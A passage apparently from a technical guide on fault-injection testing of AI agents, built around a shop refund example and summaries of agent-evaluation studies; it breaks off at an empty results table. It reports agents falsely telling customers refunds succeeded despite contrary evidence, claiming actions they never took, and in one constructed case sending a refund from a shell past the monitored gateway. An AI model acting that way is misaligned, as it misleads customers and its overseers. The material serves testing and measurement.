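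Kaynar and colleagues' results include runs in which the fault never occurred or changed nothing. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the targeted call, so no fault occurred. The truncation fault fired in 307 of the 324 runs in its condition but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the reply had only one row. That left 223 runs with altered data. If every fabrication came from those runs, the rate among them would be about 56%, compared with the published 38.3%.

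The experiment also graded the agents' answers rather than changes to stored records, and two of the four models date from 2024. It is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to a bad order lookup than of how often a current agent would report a refund that never happened.

### Changing one response in a recorded run

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a program for repeating the same failure while a developer tries to fix it. The agent first does the task with working tools, and the program saves every tool response. When the agent repeats the task and makes the same calls, the program returns the saved responses but changes one of them. If the agent takes a different path, later calls go to the real tools. The developer can then add a safeguard, run the agent a third time with the same fault and see whether it passes the checks it failed before.

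The tool comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults, which cover failed calls, bad data and attacks such as hidden instructions. Of five combinations of model and harness, the best passed 105 scenarios and the worst passed 77. All five did worst on silent data faults. In one scenario, an agent has to find India's current population, and the injector replaces a 2024 figure with one from the 2011 census. Three of the five reported the old figure as current, although the data they received included the year.

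The repairs worked only for some faults. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the weakest agent, and it passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three. With stale data, it passed three scenarios instead of four. When all the safeguards were combined, it passed only six timeout scenarios. Small differences mean little here, because this agent passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison but only 72 in the baseline of the repair experiment. A confirmed fix also covers only the one fault injected in that scenario.

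The first run makes real tool calls, so Mazumder and Lia recommend live use only with read-only or sandboxed servers. Replay is also a problem for refunds, because a replayed `issue_refund` call returns the saved reply without contacting the payment service. If the agent then takes a new path and queries the ledger, it will find whatever the first run left there. The shop could use replay for faults in lookups, but for faults in refunds it should reset the isolated copy and run the agent again.

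### Writes after a failed lookup

A fault in a lookup can also show whether an agent will change data without the information it needs. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces APIFault, a method for testing this. APIFault injects service faults into lookups that a task requires and leaves the task, the tools, the simulated user and the benchmark's score unchanged. After the first failed lookup, it checks whether the agent had grounds for each later write. The only accepted grounds are successful tool results and facts that the rules allow the agent to take from the user.

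In airline tasks from tau2-bench, agents that tried to work around the faults sometimes completed the task but made unsupported changes. Rules that made the agent stop, hand the case to a person or check the information again reduced these changes. They also made the agent less autonomous and passed more work to people or fallback procedures.

At the shop, the injector could make every lookup of order 1042 fail. If the agent then issues the refund on the customer's word, the ledger may still be correct, but the gateway log will show no successful lookup before the refund. The run fails the part of the specification that lists what the agent must check first. Rabinovich and colleagues found agents that skipped such checks when the tools worked. This fault tests whether an agent that normally looks up the order will wait to issue the refund when the lookup fails.

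## Interpreting what a fault-injection run shows

Suppose the injector blocks the refund on order 1042, the tool replies "refund processed", and the agent tells the customer that her 86 dollars are on the way. The agent has accepted the fault. It may have checked the ledger, found no refund and ignored this. It may have checked only after writing to the customer. Or it may never have checked, so nothing in its context contradicted the tool's reply. An agent that ignores the evidence needs a different fix from one that never collects it.

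### What counts as contrary evidence

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built a fault-injection benchmark around this distinction. They count an observation as contrary evidence only if it meets five conditions, illustrated here with the shop's refund:

| Condition | Requirement | An observation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the faulty reply | Last night's sales report |
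| Entity | It concerns the same order or record | Ledger entries for order 1024 |
| Scope | It concerns the state or request that the reply describes | A ledger query from before the refund request |
| Independence | The injector has not altered it to agree with the fault | A ledger reply that the injector changed to "one refund" |
| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent can know about the task and tools, it contradicts the reply | An empty result from a ledger copy that may lag by five seconds |

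Only information that reaches the agent counts, not what the tester knows about the ledger. The last row applies to many refund tests. An agent that sees an empty ledger one second after the acknowledgement and still believes the refund went through may be too trusting, but it hasn't ignored proof that the refund failed.

### The timing of the evidence

He and colleagues then locate three events in each run. The faulty reply reaches the agent at time $T_F$. The contrary evidence is complete at $T_E$, which is infinite if the evidence never arrives. The agent's first use of the affected fact after receiving the faulty reply is at $T_S$. A use is any message, tool call or handover that depends on the fact, whether or not the agent gets it right, so "I can't confirm your refund yet" counts. A lookup counts only if its arguments depend on the fact. A run is classed as "before" if the evidence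 is complete before the first use ($T_E < T_S$), "late" if it is complete only afterwards, and "absent" if it never arrives.

In the following constructed runs, the agent makes the same false claim to the customer each time, and the ledger query returns a current and complete answer:

| Step | Evidence before use | Evidence late | Evidence absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool replies "refund processed" | The same | The same |
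| 2 | Agent queries the ledger and finds no refund | Agent says the refund went through | Agent says the refund went through |
| 3 | Agent says the refund went through | Agent queries the ledger and finds no refund | Run ends |

All three runs support the claim that the agent passed the error on, but only the first supports the stronger claim that it accepted a false acknowledgement despite contrary evidence.

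He and colleagues also made sure each agent had a fair chance. For every case, they recorded a permitted sequence of calls that would have produced the evidence before the first use. They tested an agent on a case only after it had completed the same task without a fault. This left 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, in the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench. Five models produced 1,191 faulted runs.

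### The suppressed reservation update

In the fault most like the shop's false acknowledgement, the agent asks the airline's tool to change the flight on a reservation. The injector blocks the update but lets the tool report success. If the agent then reads the reservation, it sees the old flight.

The main analysis used one run for each case and model, 141 in all. In 101 of them (72%), the agent accepted the false acknowledgement. He and colleagues report when the evidence arrived in these 101 runs, and the totals for each class follow from the shares they give for each model:

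| Contrary evidence | Runs | Runs in which the agent accepted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The 72% is a fair measure of how often the error spread, but the first row is the one that measures how often agents disregard an unchanged reservation, which is 17 of 57, or 30%. Counting every accepted run in which the evidence eventually appeared would raise the count from 17 to 44, but in 27 of those 44 runs the agent made its claim before the evidence appeared.

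The models also differed greatly in how often they checked. GPT-5.6-luna had the evidence before use in all 29 of its runs and accepted the fault once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never obtained the evidence in 30 runs and accepted the fault every time. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs show that it doesn't check, but not what it would do if it saw that the reservation was unchanged.

The gap between 30% and 100% doesn't prove that reading the reservation prevents false claims, since a model that checks may be more cautious in other ways. Two paired experiments give stronger evidence. In one, He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back. Readbacks fell from 61 to 18 of 115 runs, and none of the 18 came before the agent first used the result. Acceptance of the false acknowledgement rose from 76 runs to all 115. In the other, they changed the stored reservation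 to agree with the false acknowledgement, and acceptance rose from 47 to all 56 runs. This suggests that the agents in the nine runs without acceptance before the change had rejected the acknowledgement because of what they read.

An agent's readback rate therefore depends partly on the interface. If the shop's test version of `issue_refund` ends its reply with "check the ledger to confirm" and the production version doesn't, the test will make the agent look more careful than it is in production. The tester also has to classify every run separately, because the class can change when a run is repeated. Among 89 combinations of case and model that He and colleagues ran more than once, 11 changed class between repetitions.

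### Evidence that the agent has but does not use

Two other faults in the benchmark left evidence of the error in the same reply. In the first, the injector moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight, and agents accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs. In the second, it changed the payment type but left a payment identifier that contradicted it, and agents accepted the change in 89 of 150 runs. Telling these agents to look up the reservation wouldn't help, because they had already looked it up.

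Evidence also goes unused in failures that testers did not inject. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The 88% figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed such evidence and went on to succeed.

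A model may also be able to answer correctly without calling a tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false results from web searches, document-summarising agents and arithmetic programs. The models accepted 68% of the false search results. To measure how often false results displaced answers a model could already give, Yang and colleagues first asked each question without tools and kept those that the model answered correctly at least twice in three attempts. On these questions, the models still accepted 56% of the false search results. This control works for arithmetic and well-known facts, but not for facts missing from a model's training data, such as whether the shop refunded order 1042.

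An agent may notice a problem without telling the user. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in 88% and 96% of the cases where they passed on a false arithmetic result. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search or arithmetic result included a warning to the user.

He and colleagues likewise separate avoiding an error from correcting it later. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation only after claiming success, 26 no longer endorsed the claim at the end. Of the 17 that had seen it beforehand and claimed success anyway, 14 still endorsed the claim at the end. A corrected statement doesn't show that the flight was changed. In a refund test, the tester should record whether the agent made a false claim, whether it withdrew the claim, and whether the ledger ended up correct.

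### How well automatic analysis finds these events

Locating the evidence and its first use by hand is slow. He and colleagues had three people label 120 faulted runs independently, with a fourth settling disagreements, and then compared several automatic methods with these labels. F1 combines precision and recall into one score and reaches 1 when both are perfect:

| Method | F1 for acceptance of the fault | First faulty use located exactly |
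|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with the trace, tools and policy | 0.64 | 34% |
| The same judge, also told how the evidence contradicts the fault | 0.82 | 49% |
| AgentRx, a published diagnosis tool, adapted to the benchmark | 0.82 | 51% |
| Rules learned from sound databases | 0.77 | 0% |

The methods often detected the fault itself rather than the agent's acceptance of it. When the agent had rejected the fault and the method gave a verdict, the better-informed judge wrongly reported acceptance in 16 of 20 runs, and the learned rules did so in 29 of 32.

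AgentRx had the opposite problem when the trace contained no contrary evidence. It found 93% of accepted faults when the evidence came before use and 90% when it came late, but only 9% when it never came, probably because a trace without a contradiction looks like an ordinary success. At the shop, the runs without contrary evidence would be those in which the agent accepts the false acknowledgement and never opens the ledger.

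The measurements that He and colleagues designed for their own faults did much better. They agreed with the reviewers on the step at which the evidence arrived in all 57 runs where both located it, and on the step at which it was first used in 111 of 115. A tester who controls the injector can do something similar, taking the time of the fault from the injector's log and the times of the ledger queries and their results from the gateway log. A judge or a person then only has to decide which message first relied on the refund.

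### How often agents report problems when nothing is wrong

A tester also needs to know what the agent does without a fault. If it tells one customer in four that it can't confirm a successful refund, it will appear to notice many false acknowledgements when faults are injected.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured this baseline in 1,920 trials. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking, messaging and a file system. In each faulted trial, one call timed out, failed because its tool was missing or a parameter had been renamed, or returned a plausible but wrong value. Later calls worked normally. A language model then read the call, its result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether there had been a fault. Its answers matched Kraishan's labels in 86% of 92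 trials, with a kappa of 0.69.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They also reported one in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so some agents that seemed to notice a quiet fault may have been reacting to something else.

A rough correction is possible. Let $b$ be the rate at which agents report problems anyway, $d$ the share of faults they really notice, and $r$ the observed rate. If these unrelated reports are equally common with and without a fault, then

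$$r = d + (1-d)b, \qquad d = \frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

For Kraishan's results, this gives

$$d_{\text{loud}} = \frac{0.913-0.268}{0.732} \approx 0.88, \qquad d_{\text{quiet}} = \frac{0.588-0.268}{0.732} \approx 0.44.$$

By this estimate, agents noticed fewer than half of the quiet faults. The assumption may not hold exactly, but the uncorrected 58.8% is probably too high.

A baseline can also show that a behaviour seen under faults occurs without them. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran agents 450 times each with faults, with an injector that passed everything through unchanged, and with no injector. Agents gave plausible answers with little or no support from tools in 27 runs with faults, 21 with the inactive injector and 16 with no injector. Without the last two counts, the 27 runs might suggest that failing tools drive agents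 to answer without them.

The inactive injector is worth copying. Comparing it with no injector tests whether the extra program changes the agent's behaviour, for example by slowing replies. Comparing it with the active injector isolates the effect of the faults.

### Why a raw recovery rate misleads

Kraishan counted a faulted trial as recovered if it ended in exactly the same stored state as a fault-free run of the same model and task. After a timeout, 59.6% of trials recovered. From this figure alone, a reader might conclude that one timeout caused the other 40.4% to end in a different state.

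However, two fault-free runs of the same model and task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. They disagreed in 36.7% of cases, with no fault to blame. Subtracting this baseline changes the picture:

| Condition | Same final state | Different final state | Difference beyond the clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% | 36.7% | |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 40.4% | 3.7 points |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 40.8% | 4.1 points |
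| Plausible wrong value | 60.4% | 39.6% | 2.9 points |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 60.1% | 23.4 points |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The other differences are small enough to be ordinary variation between runs.

An agent doesn't have to be very erratic to disagree with itself this often. Suppose it ends in its usual state 76% of the time and in one alternative state 24% of the time. Two independent runs then agree with probability

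$$0.76^2 + 0.24^2 \approx 0.635.$$

A fault that changed nothing would still produce a "recovery rate" of 63.5%. When the two final states differ, both might still be acceptable, since the measure only compares them with each other.

The baseline also varies between models. Two fault-free runs agreed 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning and 41.7% for DeepSeek-V3. In the faulted trials that Kraishan used to compare models, their recovery rates were 68.3% and 42.1%, respectively. The faults seem to have affected Claude more, despite its higher recovery rate, because that rate was well below its baseline while DeepSeek-V3's was close to its own. This comparison is approximate because the clean and faulted figures come from somewhat different sets of tasks. DeepSeek-V3 was also so inconsistent without faults that the effect of a fault would be harder to see.

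A refund test can avoid some of this noise by comparing the ledger with the expected-state specification instead of with another run. Harmless differences, such as an optional internal note, then don't count. The tester still needs fault-free runs, because an agent that refunds the wrong amount in 10% of ordinary cases will probably do so in some faulted cases too.

Fault-injection runs need repeating because an agent's score can change from one run to the next, even on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and settings. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim and then 0.10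 on the same claim.

Even with a good baseline, checking the final state can miss a false report. The wrong values Kraishan injected barely affected recovery, although agents failed to report them in 41% of trials. The injector changed only what the tool returned, so an agent could misinform the user and still leave the database correct. Recovery rates were nearly the same whether or not the agent reported a problem (55.6% and 55.7%), but that comparison mixes faults of different difficulty. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that reported a problem recovered somewhat more often, though the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

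### Reasoning models and reminders to check

Kraishan paired three models that reason at length before acting with versions from the same families that answer more directly. Their recovery rates after faults didn't differ reliably, but the reasoning models reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often.

Other experiments point the other way. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more answers when they could not write out their reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models accepted fewer plausible false results from all three kinds of tool.

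Part of the conflict may come from how Kraishan measured noticing. Kraishan counted an agent as not noticing the problem if it spotted it in its private reasoning but said nothing. The Qwen models in the other study often did this, and silent noticing would also fit the more frequent changes of plan. Nobody has tested this explanation on Kraishan's trials. Kraishan's result also rests on three pairs of models, one of which sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. The result is a good reason not to assume that a reasoning model is safer, but it is weak evidence that reasoning does harm.

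Kraishan also tried a simple remedy, a line in the prompt asking the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. The rate at which agents reported problems rose by 0.6 percentage points for one Claude model and 2.5 for its reasoning counterpart, both well within the range of chance. For quiet faults, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only these two models.

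Yang and colleagues had modest success with a more specific instruction to verify conflicting results through further tool calls. Averaged over six models, acceptance of false arithmetic results fell from 40% to 30%, and acceptance of false search results fell from 75% to 70%. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to the wording alone. Still, the shop would do better to test the instruction "look up the refund in the ledger before writing to the customer" than a general reminder to be careful, because the tester can see in the gateway log whether the agent complied.

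### Claims that each design supports

The same sentence, "the agent handles false acknowledgements well", could rest on very different experiments. These are the main designs and the claims that a tester can make from them:

| Design | Supported claim | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Faulted runs only | How often the agent passed on the planted error | Could the agent have known, and what happens without a fault? |
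| Faulted and fault-free runs of the same tasks | How much the fault changed reports or final states | Did the agent fail to look, or ignore what it saw? |
| Faulted runs with the evidence timed | How often the agent accepted the error after evidence had reached it | Would evidence have helped in the other runs? |
| The same fault with one feature changed, such as a cue | What that change did in these tasks | Does it work in other tools? |
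| Saved model responses replayed under faults | Whether the surrounding software prevents duplicates and recovers | Would a model notice the fault and report it honestly? |

Xu used the last design, which removes variation in the model's output and so makes different versions of the software easy to compare. But the fault never reaches the model, so even a perfect result can't show that the agent would tell the customer the truth.

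Each rate should be calculated from only the runs relevant to it. For the suppressed update, that is 141 runs for how often the error spread and 57 for how often agents accepted it despite earlier evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no runs relevant to the second rate, so its result should be reported as "not observed" rather than 0% or 100%.

### Simulated tasks and small task sets

In these simulations, an agent that reads the reservation gets the current record at once. But the shop's ledger may lag, a late refund may still arrive, and the agent may not have permission to read the ledger. Agents could also check less often when each query takes time, or more often when the tool's documentation warns of delays. He and colleagues present their rates as results for the settings they studied, not as estimates for agents in general. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents may keep acting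 when the experimenter withholds decisive evidence. It also warns against treating results from its controlled settings as safety certificates for deployed systems.

Many trials can also come from few tasks. Kraishan's 58.8% for quiet faults is based on 374 trials. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 54% to 64%. But the trials reuse the same 24 tasks, and a wrong value is easier to spot in some tasks than in others. Kraishan's interval, which allows for this, is 45.7% to 71.2%. Xu's 7,513 trials on each platform likewise used only 42 distinct proposed actions.

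Repeating a task shows how consistently the agent handles it, but the shop's tester needs new tasks to learn whether the result carries over. A hundred runs of order 1042, for example, would give little evidence of how the agent handles a partial refund to a gift card. The tester should therefore vary the order, the amount, the payment method and the customer's wording before adding more repetitions.

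## Matching the records and estimating what was missed

For each run, the tester now has the agent's report, the gateway log, the changes in the ledger and the expected-state specification. The tester matches these refund by refund and examines any entries left unmatched.

### The matching procedure

1. Pair each refund request in the gateway log with a refund in the ledger, using the request identifier.
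2. Pair each action that the agent claims with a request in the same run.
3. Pair each expected change with a refund in the ledger, by order, amount and card.
4. List everything without a partner, on every side.
5. Check any condition that applies to the run as a whole.

In each step, a record can have only one partner. Otherwise a single gateway entry could account for both refunds in a double payment.

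The identifier links the records only if the tool passes it on and the payment service stores it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 tools on servers in the Model Context Protocol's official registry. The protocol's standard labels can mark a call as safe to repeat, but they have no field for an idempotency key. A tool's support for a key can appear only in its own input schema, so the tester has to check each tool. Without a shared identifier, the tester can pair records by run, order, amount and time, and should mark these pairs as inferred.

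The agent's message to the customer has no identifier either, so a person or a program has to extract the order and the amount from it. At this step, it is easy to attach a genuine record to the wrong claim. When Hu and colleagues removed one of the checks that tie a claim to its evidence, their program caught only 1.6% to 6.3% of the substitutions that the check was meant to catch.

Trofimov and Novikov also distinguish what happened from what the caller knows, so the tester should record the tool's reply and the ledger's content in separate columns. If the readback doesn't show whether a refund exists, the run counts as unresolved.

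The last step is necessary because every pair can match even when the run went wrong. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget. At the shop, two partial refunds of 50 dollars could each look correct but together exceed the 86 dollars the customer had paid.

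### What each mismatch suggests

This table assumes that the specification requires one refund of 86 dollars on order 1042:

| Agent's report | Gateway log | Ledger | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded | Success | No refund | Tool replied before the commit, or the readback is wrong | Query again later, then read the payment service's queue and rejection log |
| Refund failed | Timeout | One refund | Reply lost after the commit | Did the agent look in the ledger? |
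| Refunded | No entry | One refund | Bypass, lost log entry, or a refund by someone else | Account that issued the refund, tool server's log |
| Refunded | No entry | No refund | Invented call, or the harness dropped the request | Harness log |
| Refunded | One success | Two refunds | Retry between the gateway and the payment service | Tool server's log, idempotency keys |
| Refunded | Success for 86 dollars | 68 dollars | Tool changed the amount | Tool's request to the payment service |
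| Refunded | Success for order 1024 | Refund on order 1024 | Agent chose the wrong order, or the specification is wrong | Customer's message |
| No mention of a refund | Success | One refund | Agent left it out | Full transcript |
| Refund refused | No entry | No refund | Agent misread the policy, or the specification is wrong | Returns policy |

To find unreported actions like the one in the second-to-last row, the tester has to start from the calls and look for a claim that matches each one. Basu's program can do this by listing receipts that the agent's answer never cites.

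### Two hundred runs

In a constructed example, the tester runs 200 refund tasks in the isolated copy, each requiring one refund on a different order. In 170 runs, all the records agree. In 12, the tool acknowledged a refund that isn't in the ledger. In five, the ledger contains a refund that the tool never acknowledged. In four, the refund has no gateway entry, and in nine, the agent reported a refund without making any call.

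The gateway log contains 187 requests and the ledger contains 179 refunds. Pairing them shows 12 requests without a refund and four refunds without a request. From the totals alone, a reader would infer that eight refunds were missing.

The tester then looks for the cause of each mismatch, starting with the instruments, because a faulty readback or log can make a sound agent look dishonest. To test the readback, the tester repeats the query later and by another path. To test the log, the tester looks for the missing request in a record that the gateway doesn't write. If both hold up, the tester compares the request that the tool received with what the tool did and what it replied. The tester blames the agent only for what it did with the information it had. Suppose the follow-up finds this:

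| Mismatch | Runs | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged, not stored | 8 | Payment service rejected the refund after the tool had replied "processed" | Tool |
| Acknowledged, not stored | 4 | Refund appears in a later query | Readback |
| Stored, not acknowledged | 5 | Connection dropped after the commit | Connection |
| Stored, no gateway entry | 2 | Agent sent the request from its shell | Agent |
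| Stored, no gateway entry | 2 | Tool server's log has the gateway's identifier for the request | Log |
| Reported, no call | 6 | Harness dropped the request | Harness |
| Reported, no call | 3 | Model never requested a refund | Agent |

Six of the 30 mismatches came from the tester's instruments, which leaves 24 real failures. If the agent claimed success in all 12 runs with a missing refund, false successes fall from 21 to 17, or 8.5% of runs.

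One run can contain more than one fault. Suppose that in three of the five runs with a lost acknowledgement, the agent told the customer that the refund had failed. The agent didn't cause the timeout, but it had no grounds for that statement. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without an attack, judges an action and the later report of it separately when they occur at different steps. An agent that tries to edit a page without permission, gets an error and then says it has changed the title has made two mistakes. Likewise, the tool was wrong in all eight false acknowledgements, and the agent was also at fault if the specification required it to check the ledger.

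Following up only the mismatches creates a bias, because the tester can remove false alarms but can't find failures among the other 170 runs. The tester should therefore investigate a random sample of those runs just as thoroughly.

### Errors that come from the instruments

The expected results can be wrong for a large share of tasks. Gurram audited 945 tasks with simulated tools and found that the stored answer key contradicted the question in 360 of them (38%). In some cases, the program that generated the tasks had drawn one random value for the question and a different one for the answer key. The agents got 27.5% of the tasks right when scored with the stored keys and 46.8% when scored with answers derived from the questions.

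Agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out such errors. Three people who labelled a sample of Gurram's runs agreed closely, but they had only descriptions of the tasks, not the correct values. Their majority label disagreed with Gurram's scoring program in 18 cases. The tools' outputs supported the program in 16 of these, and the other two were ambiguous.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied the airline tasks of tau2-bench, whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool returning an error. They therefore added gates, short programs that read the stored data before a write and block the write if it breaks a particular rule. With four gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a larger repetition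 of the experiment gave almost the same gain.

To score a run, the benchmark replays the recorded calls in a fresh environment that has no gates. A ticket cancellation that a gate blocked during the run could go through in the replay, and the run could then fail because of a change that never happened. Reddy and colleagues prevented this by removing blocked calls from the record before the replay. The shop's tester would face the same problem when reconstructing the ledger from a gateway log that doesn't mark blocked refunds.

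The gates themselves were sometimes wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the benchmark's correct sequence of actions, for the four gates and a fifth that they had considered:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Basic economy rules | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
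| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |

Of the baggage gate's 42 alarms, 40 were not violations. In the retail tasks, a coding error made a gate block corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. Rerunning a gate won't expose such errors, so a tester has to check a sample of its decisions against known answers.

The readback query needs the same scrutiny. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that an incomplete check can pass a partial success as complete, while an overly strict check can reject a change that isn't visible yet.

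### Planting mismatches to test the test

Investigating mismatches doesn't show how many others the test missed. To estimate this, a colleague can plant mismatches and keep a list of them. The person doing the matching must not see the list.

To test the gateway log and the readback as well as the matching, the colleague has to cause real mismatches in the isolated copy, such as a refund that bypasses the gateway or one that the payment service drops after the acknowledgement. Editing copies of the saved records, for example by deleting a ledger entry, would test only the matching.

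Suppose the colleague plants 40 mismatches in a new batch of runs. The tester finds 30 of them, along with six natural mismatches that nobody planted. The test's sensitivity, the share of mismatches it finds, is then about

$$s = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75,$$

and the estimated number of natural mismatches is

$$\frac{6}{0.75} = 8.$$

The test probably missed about two mismatches. This estimate assumes that natural mismatches are as easy to find as planted ones, and that all six it found are real.

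The assumption often fails because quiet faults are harder to find. Suppose that 20 of the plants were loud and 20 quiet, and that the tester found all the loud ones but only ten of the quiet ones. If the natural mismatches are all quiet, the right sensitivity is 0.5, and the estimate becomes

$$\frac{6}{0.5} = 12.$$

In this example, some evidence suggests that they are all quiet. The test found every loud planted fault, so if none of the six natural mismatches is loud, few loud ones probably remain.

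These estimates are rough. Finding ten of 20 plants is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 30% to 70%, so the estimate of 12 could be as low as nine or as high as 20, even before allowing for chance in the number of natural mismatches found. The calculation also doesn't account for kinds of mismatch that nobody planted. If the test never checks store credit, it will miss all unauthorised store credit, however well it does with refunds.

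### How well models find injected faults

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models as fault detectors. They injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant. The resulting set had 250 traces with a fault and 25 without. The injector recorded each fault's type and, where applicable, its location in a separate file that the detectors did not see, and the researchers removed all traces of the injection from the data the detectors received. They also compared every faulty trace with a fault-free run of the same task to check that the fault had left the expected signal. If it hadn't, they repaired the injector instead of dropping the case, because dropping it would have made the set easier.

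Five models each read one trace at a time and ranked the possible faults. Their first choice was correct in 13.6% to 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. They identified the right component in 20% to 31% of the cases that had a location, and both the fault and the component in 8% to 22%. Counting a fault as found if it was among the model's first three choices, the two models with the most finds did as follows:

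| Fault (25 traces each) | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 | 25 |
| Timeout between agents | 23 | 20 |
| Slow tool | 11 | 9 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 10 | 3 |
| Slow reply between agents | 7 | 13 |
| Corrupted tool output | 4 | 5 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | 3 | 5 |
| Same call repeated | 2 | 6 |
| Guardrail bypassed | 1 | 1 |
| Oversized response | 0 | 1 |
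| No fault, correctly recognised | 22 | 24 |

An overall sensitivity would hide these differences. DeepSeek-v4-pro found 34% of the faults, including nearly all the explicit errors but only one of the 25 bypassed guardrails (checks that should block a forbidden request). The injector had replaced the guardrail's verdict with "pass", which looks the same as a genuine approval.

Showing the models a fault-free run of the same task helped them find some faults. Qwen3-14B found oversized responses 55 percentage points more often and slow tools 35 points more often. But no model got better at finding bypassed guardrails, and corrupted outputs became harder to find. A ledger is more useful for such faults because it contains information that isn't in the trace.

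The results may understate what a good detector could do. Four of the five models were small, and Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't test a simple rule-based program, which could easily count repeated calls or flag a 15-second delay. When they reran DeepSeek-v4-pro, its first choice changed for 48% of traces, although its overall accuracy moved by less than a point. So a tester could report the model's overall detection rate with some confidence, but shouldn't rely on its verdict about one customer's refund.

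### When the test finds nothing

A clean batch of runs doesn't prove that mismatches never happen. If they occur at a rate $p$, the probability that $n$ independent runs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a mismatch, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about $3/300$, or 1%, for the mismatch rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 batches of 300 runs would have no mismatches.

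The rule assumes that the test would have found any mismatch. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which concerns a tapeworm infection, builds the sensitivity of the test into its calculation. Without false alarms, the expected number of positive results is $nps$ rather than $np$, so the limit becomes

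$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns} = \frac{3}{300 \times 0.75} \approx 1.33\%.$$

With the sensitivity of 0.5 for quiet faults, it would be 2%.

Veterinary researchers face the same problem when they try to show that a region is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists three common assumptions that usually fail: the test is perfect, all animals are equally likely to be infected, and all are equally likely to be tested. Refunds also differ in risk, since those sent to a closed card account are more likely to be rejected late. Meletis and colleagues point out that testing high-risk animals more often can make a search for disease more effective. The tester can likewise include more closed accounts, but the limit then applies to that mix of cases and not to the shop's ordinary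 refunds.

Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent, because a task that goes well once is likely to go well again. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for the similar problem of cows from the same herd with a design effect,

$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho,$$

where $b$ is the number of animals sampled from each herd and $\rho$ measures how similar animals in a herd are, from 0 to 1. In one of its examples, this raises the number of cattle needed from 545 to 1,477. If the tester's 300 runs consist of 30 tasks with ten runs each and $\rho$ is 0.2, then $D$ is 2.8 and the runs are worth only about 107 independent ones. The limit rises from 1% to 2.8%, or 3.7% with a sensitivity of 0.75. If repeated runs always gave the same result, only the 30 tasks would count and the limit would be about 10% even with a perfect test. A batch without any mismatches can't show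 how similar the runs are, so the tester has to take $\rho$ from earlier tests or use new tasks instead of repetitions.

### What to state in the results

For the 200 refund tasks, the tester could report the following, using the sensitivity measured in the separate batch with planted mismatches:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
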